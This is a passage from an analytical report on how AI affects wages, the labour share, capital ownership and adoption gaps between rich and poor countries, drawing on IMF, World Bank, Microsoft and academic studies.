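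The finding on education is weak. It comes from correlations over the whole period, most of which was before ChatGPT. When He and colleagues tested whether pay fell more after 2022 in more educated neighbourhoods, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Some of their estimates are also too large to believe, including one implying that neighbourhoods one standard deviation higher in required education advertise more than five times the pay. Advertised pay in exposed areas had already been falling since 2021, when the government was tightening its regulation of technology companies, but He and colleagues still estimated a loss after allowing for this.

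### Whether changed hiring could produce these wage patterns

Average pay can change when firms employ different people, even if no one's wage changes. Suppose graduates in an occupation earn 30 an hour on average and its four non-graduates earn 18, 20, 22 and 24. The non-graduates average 21, so graduates earn 43% more. If the two lowest-paid non-graduates leave and aren't replaced, the non-graduate average rises to 23 and the graduate advantage falls to 30%.

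Changes in hiring could therefore explain some of the fall in the return to schooling, but they explain the results on experience less easily. If firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, the average beginner's pay would rise and the gap between beginners and experienced workers would narrow. Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead found that pay rose more steeply with experience early in careers. Changes in who is employed could produce that pattern only if weaker beginners left within a year or two, so that those remaining after three to five years were unusually able. The researchers acknowledge that this could account for part of their early-career result.

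Survey data show only small changes in the make-up of the workforce. In occupations exposed to AI, the share of college-educated workers rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, and the share under 30 fell by 1.4 points. But surveys don't record ability, and firms that hire fewer people can be choosier in ways that don't show up in years of schooling.

The Beijing figures are more vulnerable to changes in the mix of jobs advertised, because they come entirely from vacancies. If companies in a neighbourhood advertise fewer senior posts, average advertised pay there falls even when each post pays the same as before.

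Following the same people over time removes most of this problem. The Danish study did this and found no effect on earnings. The ADP data, analyzed the same way, showed slightly slower pay growth among people who stayed in exposed jobs. Both results concern average pay, so the pay advantage of education could still have shrunk.

### Gaps by age, education and pay

The strongest evidence of a change in inequality is for a wider gap between age groups. Workers who already have jobs have mostly kept them, while people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI find fewer openings. Women's occupations are more exposed than men's at every age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found steeper employment declines among young women than among young men.

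Wage statistics understate this gap. The 90-10 wage ratio leaves out people without jobs, so it could even fall as firms hire fewer low-paid beginners. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in exposed ones. None of these studies tracked the people firms didn't hire, so we don't know how many took worse-paid jobs, stayed in education or went to firms outside the sample.

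AI may also open jobs to people who couldn't get them before. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, especially into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This doesn't show that AI raised their pay, because people often change jobs when they have a better offer. Too few people have switched so far to affect average earnings. But in Althoff and Reichardt's model, wage gaps narrow only if workers make this kind of move.

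According to AI World, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that cuts in junior jobs were largest among people with mid-level educational backgrounds and smaller among those with more or less education. The fall in the return to schooling would narrow pay gaps between more and less educated people in exposed occupations, mostly because the more educated earn less than they otherwise would.

Any effect across the whole pay scale is still small. Before ChatGPT, typical pay in the most exposed quarter of occupations was nearly twice that in the least exposed quarter, so a relative loss of 3% to 5% for highly educated workers in the most exposed jobs narrows the gap only slightly. The ADP figures cover only base pay, not bonuses, commissions or company shares. These matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs, so the figures could miss a rise in inequality at the top.

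## How much of the gain goes to owners instead of workers?

Economists measure how income is split between workers and owners with the labour share, the proportion of income that goes to workers. Payroll records can't show this split because they don't cover what employers keep. In the United States, the labour share is at its lowest since the official series began, but much of the fall came before firms could have used generative AI.

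### The American labour share since 1947

Workers received 52.8% of the value of US business output as pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series covers about three-quarters of the economy and leaves out government, non-profits and farms, according to the bureau's *Estimating the US labor share*.

Workers' share was 65.8% in 1947 and still 62.8% at the end of 2000, according to older data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By the end of 2011 it had dropped to 56.0%, which accounts for about 10 of the 13 points it has lost since 1947. It recovered to 58.4% by autumn 2016 and has since fallen 5.6 points. The bureau revises its figures, so comparisons between old and new releases are approximate. Part of the latest fall came before ChatGPT. Owners' share of income made its largest jump in 2020 and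 2021, according to *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis by DiSalvo and York for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank.

The labour share falls when productivity grows faster than inflation-adjusted pay, as the economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* In the year to mid-2026, US output per hour rose 2.2% while real hourly pay slipped 0.1%. If the prices of what businesses sell rose as fast as consumer prices, the labour share fell by about 2.3%, or a little over one percentage point.

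Inflation accounts for much of the fall in the labour share. Hourly pay rose 3.7% before inflation, but consumer prices rose slightly faster. With the same pay growth and 2% inflation, the labour share would have fallen by only about 0.5% of its level. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, blames weak real pay on an oil-driven rise in prices. He also thinks the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*).

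### Income that reaches no one

On a broader measure that covers the whole economy, workers received 50.4% of all US income in the second quarter of 2026 and 49.6% in the third, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Owners received only part of the rest. DiSalvo and York calculate that profits, interest and rent came to about 17% of all income in the second quarter. Nearly as much went to replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10% went to taxes on production and company profits. The remaining 6.7% went to people who run their own businesses, whose income mixes pay for their work with a return on their investment.

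After removing depreciation and these taxes, DiSalvo and York put workers' share at 68.3%, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s. Owners' share rose from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. Dean Baker, an economist who usually takes the opposite side in tax debates, also found no long-term decline in workers' share of companies' net income, which was 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023.

The distinction between gross output and net output, which subtracts the cost of replacing equipment, matters more with AI because computer chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose a firm produces 100, pays 60 in wages, spends 10 replacing equipment and keeps 30 as profit. It then starts renting out computing power, which raises output to 110 and replacement costs to 20. Wages and profit stay the same. Labour's share of gross output falls from 60% to 55%, although the owners have gained nothing,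 while its share of net output stays at 67%.

Two other measurement problems make the fall in the labour share look larger. US statisticians now count research as investment instead of a running cost, which adds the spending to measured output and to owners' income. Counting intellectual property this way moves the start of the American decline back to 1947, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). Spending on AI research can lower the measured labour share in the same way before the resulting models bring in any money. Tax rules have also encouraged doctors, lawyers and consultants who own their firms to take their earnings as profit. Bernstein cites an estimate by Zidar and Zwick that this explains about a third of the fall.

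These corrections greatly reduce the long decline but don't eliminate it. Even in DiSalvo and York's figures, owners' share of net income has risen by more than 5 percentage points since 2000, and workers receive a smaller share than in the 1970s.

### Attempts to measure AI's part

If AI had raised output per hour by 2% and workers had received none of the gain, the labour share would have fallen by about one percentage point. AI could therefore explain only a small part of the decline so far, unless it had already raised productivity a lot.

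The most direct estimate comes from Europe. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, compared regions' AI patenting with changes in their labour shares after 2000. The sample covers 238 regions in 21 countries, according to Minniti, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*. When a region's AI patenting doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5% to 1.6% of its level. Overall, they estimate that AI may have lowered the average labour share of 52% by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points.

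Highly and moderately educated workers lost the most, mainly through lower wages. For less educated workers, a small rise in employment partly made up for lower pay. This fits the idea that AI competes with better-paid workers, but the study provides little evidence about generative AI. The patents date largely from before 2018, when most AI classified or predicted things and couldn't write. They also show where people invented AI, which may not be the region or country where firms use it. Minniti and colleagues controlled for other research spending, investment, changes in industry and market concentration, but regions that produce AI patents may still differ in ways the data don't capture.

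Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found from firms' accounts that AI raised productivity at European firms by 4%, mostly because each worker had more equipment and software to work with. The firms that adopted AI didn't cut jobs, and they paid higher wages. But the share of a firm's income that goes to workers falls if pay rises by a smaller percentage than output per worker, so the owners' share can grow at these firms even as wages rise.

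The Danish records are consistent with this, since chatbot users' earnings didn't rise even when they reported large time savings. But the savings may also have been too small to affect anyone's income.

### Why the outcome depends on substitution

Economists often describe an economy in which machines and workers produce output together with this formula:

Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

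Y is output, K is the quantity of machines, L is the quantity of labour and A is the general level of productivity. The weight α reflects how many tasks machines do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines can replace workers. If firms pay for machines and workers according to what each adds to output, the division of income is:

owners' income ÷ workers' income = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

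Suppose owners start with a third of income, so the ratio of their income to workers' income is 0.5, and the number of machines per worker then rises tenfold. Each machine earns less relative to a worker because machines are less scarce. With an elasticity of 2, a machine's earnings fall to 32% of their old level relative to wages, so ten times as many machines bring in 3.2 times as much relative to wages. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.58, which gives owners 61% of income. With an elasticity of 0.5, a machine's earnings fall to 1% of their old level relative to wages, the ratio drops to 0.05, and owners get about 5%.

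| Elasticity | Owners' share after the increase | Output | Wage per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | ×1.4 | ×2.0 | ×0.2 |
| 0.92 | 29% | ×2.0 | ×2.2 | ×1.8 |
| 1 | 33% | ×2.2 | ×2.2 | ×2.2 |
| 1.5 | 52% | ×2.7 | ×1.9 | ×4.1 |
| 2 | 61% | ×3.0 | ×1.7 | ×5.4 |

Wages rise in every row, even where the owners' share nearly doubles. With an elasticity of 2, owners' income grows three times as fast as wages.

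*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites published estimates of the elasticity ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. Its own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, though the second is imprecise. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimates about 1.25, based on the fall in labour shares in countries where equipment became cheaper. At that value, owners in the example would get 44%. So economists don't agree on whether more machines have raised or lowered owners' share in the past, let alone how AI will change it.

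These estimates also come from a time when machines couldn't do most jobs. A second lorry adds little without a second driver. If lorries drive themselves, the second is worth as much as the first. AI could therefore raise the elasticity.

AI can also increase α by taking over tasks. If α rises from a third to a half while K ÷ L stays at 1, owners' share also rises to a half, whatever the elasticity, and wages fall by a quarter unless productivity improves. The wage increases in the table come from adding machines, so they aren't a forecast of how automation affects pay.

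Autor and Kausik are more optimistic. They argue that automation which lowers the labour share would raise average wages in all twelve countries, because output would grow by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

That result depends heavily on the units they use for capital. Their formula for the wage effect uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. In the United States, that capital is a few hundred dollars, so the logarithm is positive if it is measured in dollars but negative if it is measured in thousands of dollars, which reverses the result. A smaller share of a bigger total can still be worth more, but their estimate is weak evidence that this would happen. They add that wages would fall if the labour share dropped because firms had gained market power.

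### Who owns the assets

How much a shift from wages to profits widens income gaps depends on who owns company shares, and share ownership is even more concentrated than wealth as a whole. According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1% of US households own about half of these shares, the richest 10% own close to 90%, and the poorest half own 1.1%.

If AI added $100 billion a year to the profits that go to these shareholders, the richest 1% would get about $50 billion, or roughly $37,000 per household. The poorest half would get $1.1 billion, or about $16 per household. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the figures leave out shares owned through workplace pension funds, which are spread more evenly. They also leave out shareholders abroad.

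Income from shares also widens the gap over time, because owners can reinvest it. If a family earns 5% a year after inflation on its fortune and spends 3%, the fortune doubles in 35 years. If AI raises the return to 7% and spending stays at 3%, the fortune doubles in 18 years. A wage that grows 1.5% a year takes 47 years to double. A household with no savings gets nothing from the higher return, and if it has debts, it may pay more interest.

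In the standard model of economic growth, this advantage is temporary. The higher return encourages people to save, the extra savings pay for more machines, and the return falls back to its old level. Workers eventually receive the gains from automation as higher wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) changes one assumption, so that families sometimes lose the fortunes they build up, for example when an heir spends the money. Savings then don't grow enough to bring the return all the way down, so owners keep part of the gain permanently and wages may stagnate.

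In the simplest version of the model, if everyone earns the same wage, the inequality of top incomes depends only on owners' share of income after depreciation. When owners' share rises from 25% to 40%, the richest 1% of people go from getting 3.2% of all income to 6.3%, without any change in wage gaps. The actual top 1% gets far more than either figure because wages and business incomes are also unequal.

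One objection is that interest rates on safe assets such as government bonds fell for decades while computers spread. Moll and colleagues respond that the return on business capital is the relevant one, and by their measures it rose. A higher return on capital also drives the wider wealth gaps in Rockall and colleagues' study of Britain.

### If machines could do almost everything

Workers have so far received most net income because machines are of little use without them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if AI and robots could replace nearly all workers. It revisits Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth tends to concentrate when its return exceeds economic growth. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because accumulating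 capital made labour scarcer and raised wages, but would be right about a future without that need for workers. Almost all income would then go to owners, and people's shares would depend on how much they owned at the start, how much they saved and what return they earned. This would favour rich people, who tend to save more and have access to better investments.

Suppose owners receive 95% of income and wealth is distributed as it is in America today. By a rough calculation, the richest tenth would receive about 65% of all income through its assets. The poorest half would receive less than 3% through its assets and, even if everyone earned the same wage, another 2.5% from work.

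*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over ever more complex tasks. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work that machines can't yet do, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because a worker's labor is then worth no more than that of the machine that can replace it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation removes tasks faster than the economy builds the machines that make the remaining workers more productive. Nobody knows which of these cases describes our economy, so the model can't be used to determine how likely a collapse is.

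The usual argument that workers will share in the gain is that some tasks will remain with people and become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) develops this argument. Suppose customers spend 50 on tasks that machines do and 50 on tasks that people do, and need the two in fixed proportions, as a hospital needs both scans and nurses. If the machine tasks become 90% cheaper, spending on them falls to 5, and people's share of spending rises from 50% to 91%. Large productivity gains in the automated part of the economy can therefore raise the labour share.

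The reply works only while machines can't take over the remaining tasks. If they learn to do nine-tenths of the tasks people still do, again at a tenth of the cost, spending on people falls to 5 and spending on machines rises to 9.5. People's share drops to 34%, before counting any fall in pay as displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. People may always prefer some human services, such as live music or care from someone they know, but it is hard to say how much of their income they would spend on them.

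Another reply is that workers could do well even with a tiny share of income, because automation would make goods cheap. Suppose workers' total income stays at 100 a year, while owners' income starts at 50 and grows by 5% a year. After 50 years owners receive 573, and the labour share has fallen from 67% to 15%, but workers can buy as much as before. If AI made their purchases cheaper relative to wages, they could buy more. A falling labour share therefore need not make workers poorer, but inequality still grows enormously in this example. The argument also doesn't cover things that machines can't make more of, such as land. Wealthier owners could bid up land prices and make homes unaffordable for workers, even if electronics became cheap.

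Fortunes have often shrunk through bad investments, division among heirs, war or charity. Trammell and Patel think AI could weaken these forces by managing money better and making the world more stable. They conclude that a steep tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Competition could reduce the need for such a tax by passing more of AI's gains to customers, though owners of land, energy and chips could still profit.

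### The IMF's two scenarios

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearer and less complete version of this future. It reports on a December 2025 workshop at which about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed two five-year scenarios. Both assume that by the early 2030s AI can do a wide range of mental and manual work, but they differ in how quickly firms and governments use it.

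Participants expected owners of capital to take a large share of the gains in both the baseline and "runaway" scenarios. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance, skill shortages and a lack of infrastructure slow AI down, and productivity grows unevenly between industries. Unions and licensing rules help older workers keep their jobs, while younger workers are displaced more often and some stop looking for work. In the "runaway" scenario, AI spreads rapidly throughout the economy, many people lose their jobs, and economic power concentrates in a few large AI firms.

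The scenarios describe a direction for the labour share, but they come from structured discussions in which participants assumed rapid technical progress, so they aren't evidence that it will happen. The same report describes work by Kording and Marinescu that suggests a limit on the shift to owners. In it, AI takes over tasks people can do at a computer, and those workers move to physical work. Wages rise at first because the economy is more productive, then fall if too many people crowd into jobs where the amount of equipment is fixed. Eventually both wages and output may level off, since faster thinking can't make up for a shortage of physical capacity.

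A falling labour share would also weaken the state's ability to respond. Governments collect much of their revenue from wages, and many fund pensions and unemployment benefits through payroll taxes. In both IMF scenarios, that revenue shrinks as more people need support.

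## Can people and firms in poorer countries get and use AI?

Most of the evidence on pay and profits comes from rich countries, where nearly everyone who wants to use AI can. In poorer countries, many people lack electricity, an internet connection, a suitable device or a model that works well in their language.

### How many people use AI

The most frequently updated estimates come from Microsoft. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts anonymised data from its own software for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the Global North (broadly the rich countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (most others), according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026),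 a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest release.

This method is weakest where few people use Microsoft's software, for example because they go online only by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are especially uncertain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

UNDP reports that two in three people use AI in some rich countries and close to 5% do in many poor ones. These figures probably come from the same data as Microsoft's, since both organisations count 1.2 billion users. UNDP also reports that nearly 70% of users live in developing countries. This is compatible with a lower rate of use there, because Microsoft's rates imply that the Global South has about 80% of the world's working-age people.

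The poorest countries use AI much less than an average for the whole Global South suggests. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. These figures count internet addresses or devices, so someone with a phone and a laptop may count twice, which probably inflates the figure for rich countries most. They also exclude much of the traffic from China, which makes the upper-middle-income figure too low.

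By this measure, an internet user in a rich country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The gap is wider across whole populations, because 93% of people in rich countries are online, compared with only about a quarter in low-income countries. Roughly 23% of all people in rich countries used ChatGPT, compared with less than 0.2% in low-income countries. Differences in the kinds of work people do explain only a small part of this gap, since the World Bank estimates that exposure to AI is only about three times as high in rich countries as in low-income ones.

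Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per person. In September 2025, it reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% higher income per person had 0.7% higher use, so a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income doesn't explain the differences among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The data also cover only one company's product, which programmers use heavily.

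### Trying a chatbot and reorganising a business

Firms in some poorer countries seem to have caught up with US firms in using AI. The World Bank surveyed registered firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% had started using any kind of AI by 2022 and about 40% had by 2025, roughly the same as in the United States.

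But those figures don't distinguish between a firm that has tried a chatbot and one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. The gap is much wider for AI agents and automated workflows, especially among larger firms. The table shows the share of firms using each in 2026.

| | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (5–19 workers), chatbots | 17% | 24% |
| Small firms, agents or automated workflows | 8% | 14% |
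| Larger firms (20 or more), chatbots | 27% | 51% |
| Larger firms, agents or automated workflows | 14% | 42% |

Larger firms in the six countries use chatbots barely more often than small American ones. The World Bank also built an index of how advanced each firm's AI use is, based on agents, demanding tasks such as coding, use in several parts of the business and customised tools. Larger American firms score 100 by definition, and larger firms in the developing countries score 48 points lower. Among small firms the gap is only 13 points, mainly because small American firms don't do much with AI either.

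The survey leaves out most workers in poor countries. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. But some very basic businesses do use AI. In Nigeria, 21% of the surveyed firms that keep their records mainly by hand had adopted it, mostly through chatbots on a phone.

The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports on companies in which the Bank's private-investment arm has a stake. About half of these firms in Latin America and in the emerging economies of Europe and Central Asia used AI, and the share was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Outside the technology sector, 38% of professional services firms used AI, compared with 3% to 20% of firms in other industries. Poorer countries have fewer professional services firms, which lowers their average even if each industry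 adopts AI at the same rate as elsewhere.

People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in countries with the lowest incomes, while personal use is highest in rich ones. It also found that people in countries with low use hand work over to Claude more often, instead of working back and forth with it. It found the same pattern among newer users, so the difference may fade as people gain experience. The difference could also arise because early users in poorer countries are often programmers, and coding is easy to hand over.

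### Electricity, internet, phones and skills

Fewer than half of the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank, while nearly everyone in middle- and high-income countries did. Having a connection doesn't guarantee a steady supply. About half of firms in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean report power cuts, as do about three-quarters in sub-Saharan Africa.

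Internet access is the next obstacle. About a quarter of people in low-income countries and half of those in lower-middle-income countries were online in 2024. In low-income countries, a fixed broadband subscription with 5 gigabytes of data costs 29% of the average monthly income. Connection speeds there are below 25 megabits per second, compared with more than 300 in rich countries. Text chat needs little data, so slow connections mainly rule out uses that involve images, video or large files.

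Most people in poor countries would use AI on a phone, but 37% of adults in low-income countries don't own a mobile phone of any kind. A typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income there and about 4% in rich countries. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone. Handing out phones may not solve the problem. In an experiment in Tanzania, women who received free smartphones increased their household's spending, but most had sold or lost the phone within a year.

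Some services work around these obstacles. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use it without a smartphone, an internet connection or the ability to read. Nuru, a smartphone app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photo of a leaf, works offline. It does only that job, but it diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than government farm advisers.

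Literacy limits what people can do with a chatbot, and 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa can't read and understand a simple text. Microsoft estimates that 48% of people in the Global South and 70% in the Global North have basic digital skills. In the World Bank's survey, firms that don't use AI most often blamed its cost or a lack of knowledge about it.

Microsoft's figures suggest that internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South. In the first quarter of 2026, use was 1.8 times as high in the North. Among people who were online, it was 1.3 times as high, at about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. Microsoft uses internet access to make its estimates, however, so some of the link between access and use is built in. The World Bank's figures for ChatGPT also show a very large gap among people who are already online,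 so connecting the poorest countries to the internet would not be enough to close it.

### Cost and computing power

Many people can use a basic chatbot for free. A firm that wants to build AI into its own software usually pays the model's developer for each unit of text processed. Many AI companies sell this service only to customers with a credit or debit card, and small firms in poor countries may struggle to get the foreign currency they need. Lower regional prices and free downloadable models can reduce these costs, but firms still need devices, internet connections and people who know how to use them.

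The data centres that run the most capable models are concentrated in a few countries. The World Bank projects that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15% in China, though its list covered only a minority of the world's total.

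A shop in Nairobi can use a chatbot without a data centre nearby. Distance matters more to developers who want to train or adapt models, because they must rent scarce chips from abroad and pay in dollars. It also matters where internet connections fail, because the largest models can't run on a phone or laptop. According to the World Bank, a model with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) can run on such a device offline, while one with more than 100 billion needs a data centre.

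Smaller models have improved quickly, which makes poor connections less of an obstacle for simple tasks. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable. People with poor connections can therefore run AI that was impressive a few years ago, but not today's most capable models.

### Why AI works worse in some languages

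A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in billions of examples, so it gets more training in languages with a lot of digital writing. A language can have millions of speakers and still have few websites, digitised books or online discussions. The World Bank reports that even the largest models do far worse in African languages than in English or French. Adelani and colleagues (2025) built one of the main tests for African languages and found that some large models did better when software first translated the questions into English. This suggests that the models sometimes had the information needed to answer but failed to process the question in its original language.

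With enough training text, AI models can close the gap between their performance in English and in other languages. On a test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023, according to Microsoft. GPT-4o narrowed the difference to 9 points. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). Microsoft thinks these improvements helped increase AI use in Japan, and it links a jump in use in South Korea to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

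Japan and South Korea are rich and produce a great deal of text, so their experience is a poor guide to how soon models will work well in Yoruba or Lao. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that AI use is lower in countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access.

Smaller models made for particular languages can help. One trained to detect hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did better than a far larger general model. The World Bank's Nayyar told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages now outperform some others in those languages. But they may still be less capable than the best models at difficult work, and may have too few paying customers to cover the cost of making them.

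### Why the same sentence can cost more

AI developers usually charge software firms by the token. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens using a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 pieces. Developers build the list from letter sequences that are common in a large collection of text, so a common English word is often one token. Sequences from Gujarati, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, are much rarer in such collections, so the software may split a Gujarati word into single letters, or even into fragments of the code that represents each letter.

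When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in several languages. With its previous token list, the greeting took 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 145 in Gujarati, so at the same price per token it cost more than five times as much in Gujarati as in English. GPT-4o's longer list reduced the counts to 24 in English, 31 in Hindi and 33 in Gujarati, and the extra cost of Gujarati fell to just under 40%. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

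People who use a free chatbot don't pay this extra cost directly, but a company that runs a customer-service assistant does. Its assistant also responds more slowly, because the model needs more tokens to write the same reply. And since models can process only a limited number of tokens at once, the assistant can take in less of a long document.

### Is the gap closing?

The World Bank estimates that poorer countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years later than richer ones, electricity 40 years later, and computers and the internet 20 years later. The internet took six years longer to reach 3% of people in developing countries than in rich ones, and ChatGPT took five months longer. But 3% is a small share, and Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened even as new ones reached poorer countries sooner.

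Microsoft's estimates show how everyday use has changed since. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

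Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period, so the ratio between them hardly changed. At that rate, the South would reach the North's current level in about three years. By then, use in the North would probably have risen further, unless it had levelled off because most people who wanted AI already had it.

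The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries can widen even while use grows at a faster rate in the poor ones. OpenAI reported that by May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Suppose use rises by 80% in a poor country, from 1% of people to 1.8%, and by 20% in a rich one, from 25% to 30%. Use is growing four times as fast in the poor country, but the gap has widened from 24 percentage points to 28.2.

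Anthropic found no sign in its January 2026 data that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling further ahead, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. This is consistent with the nearly constant ratio in Microsoft's data.

AI use is growing quickly in some poorer countries. Of the fifteen countries where Microsoft estimates that use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, twelve are in Asia, including Laos (up 31%) and Cambodia (up 25%), and none is in Africa.

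The gap in the use of agents and automated workflows probably matters more for national income than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. The World Bank's survey measured use of these tools only in 2026, so it can't show whether larger firms in developing countries are catching up with American ones or falling further behind.

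## Will AI help poorer countries catch up?

Even with equal access to AI, some countries would gain more than others because their people do different work. In the poorest countries, most people farm, trade or run tiny businesses, and a chatbot can do little of that for them. Some economists therefore expect AI to widen income gaps between countries. Others hope it will narrow them, because poor countries are short of agronomists, accountants and engineers, and AI could supply some of what these people know.

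### How the IMF's model produces wider gaps

The most detailed estimate comes from the IMF. For *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) divided the world into eight regions and estimated how much AI would raise each one's total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. They took earlier IMF simulations for Britain, including the one by Rockall and colleagues, and adjusted them for each region:

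region's boost = Britain's boost × (region's exposure × preparedness) ÷ (Britain's exposure × preparedness) × region's access

Exposure here is the share of workers in the half of occupations that AI could affect most. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, capacity to innovate, and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can freely get AI chips, data and models, and lower if it can't.

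Because the formula multiplies these factors, a region with two-thirds of Britain's exposure and half its preparedness gets only a third of Britain's boost. When the published exposure figures are weighted by sector size, low-income countries have about 59% of American exposure and 45% of American preparedness, so their boost is roughly 27% of the American one.

Cerutti and colleagues then put these boosts into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and interest rates. They used two sizes of boost, 1.5% and 4.3% in the United States over ten years, because economists disagree so much about AI's effect on productivity. The table shows how much higher each region's output is after a decade.

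| Region | Preparedness | Extra output, small boost | Extra output, large boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
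| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.2% |

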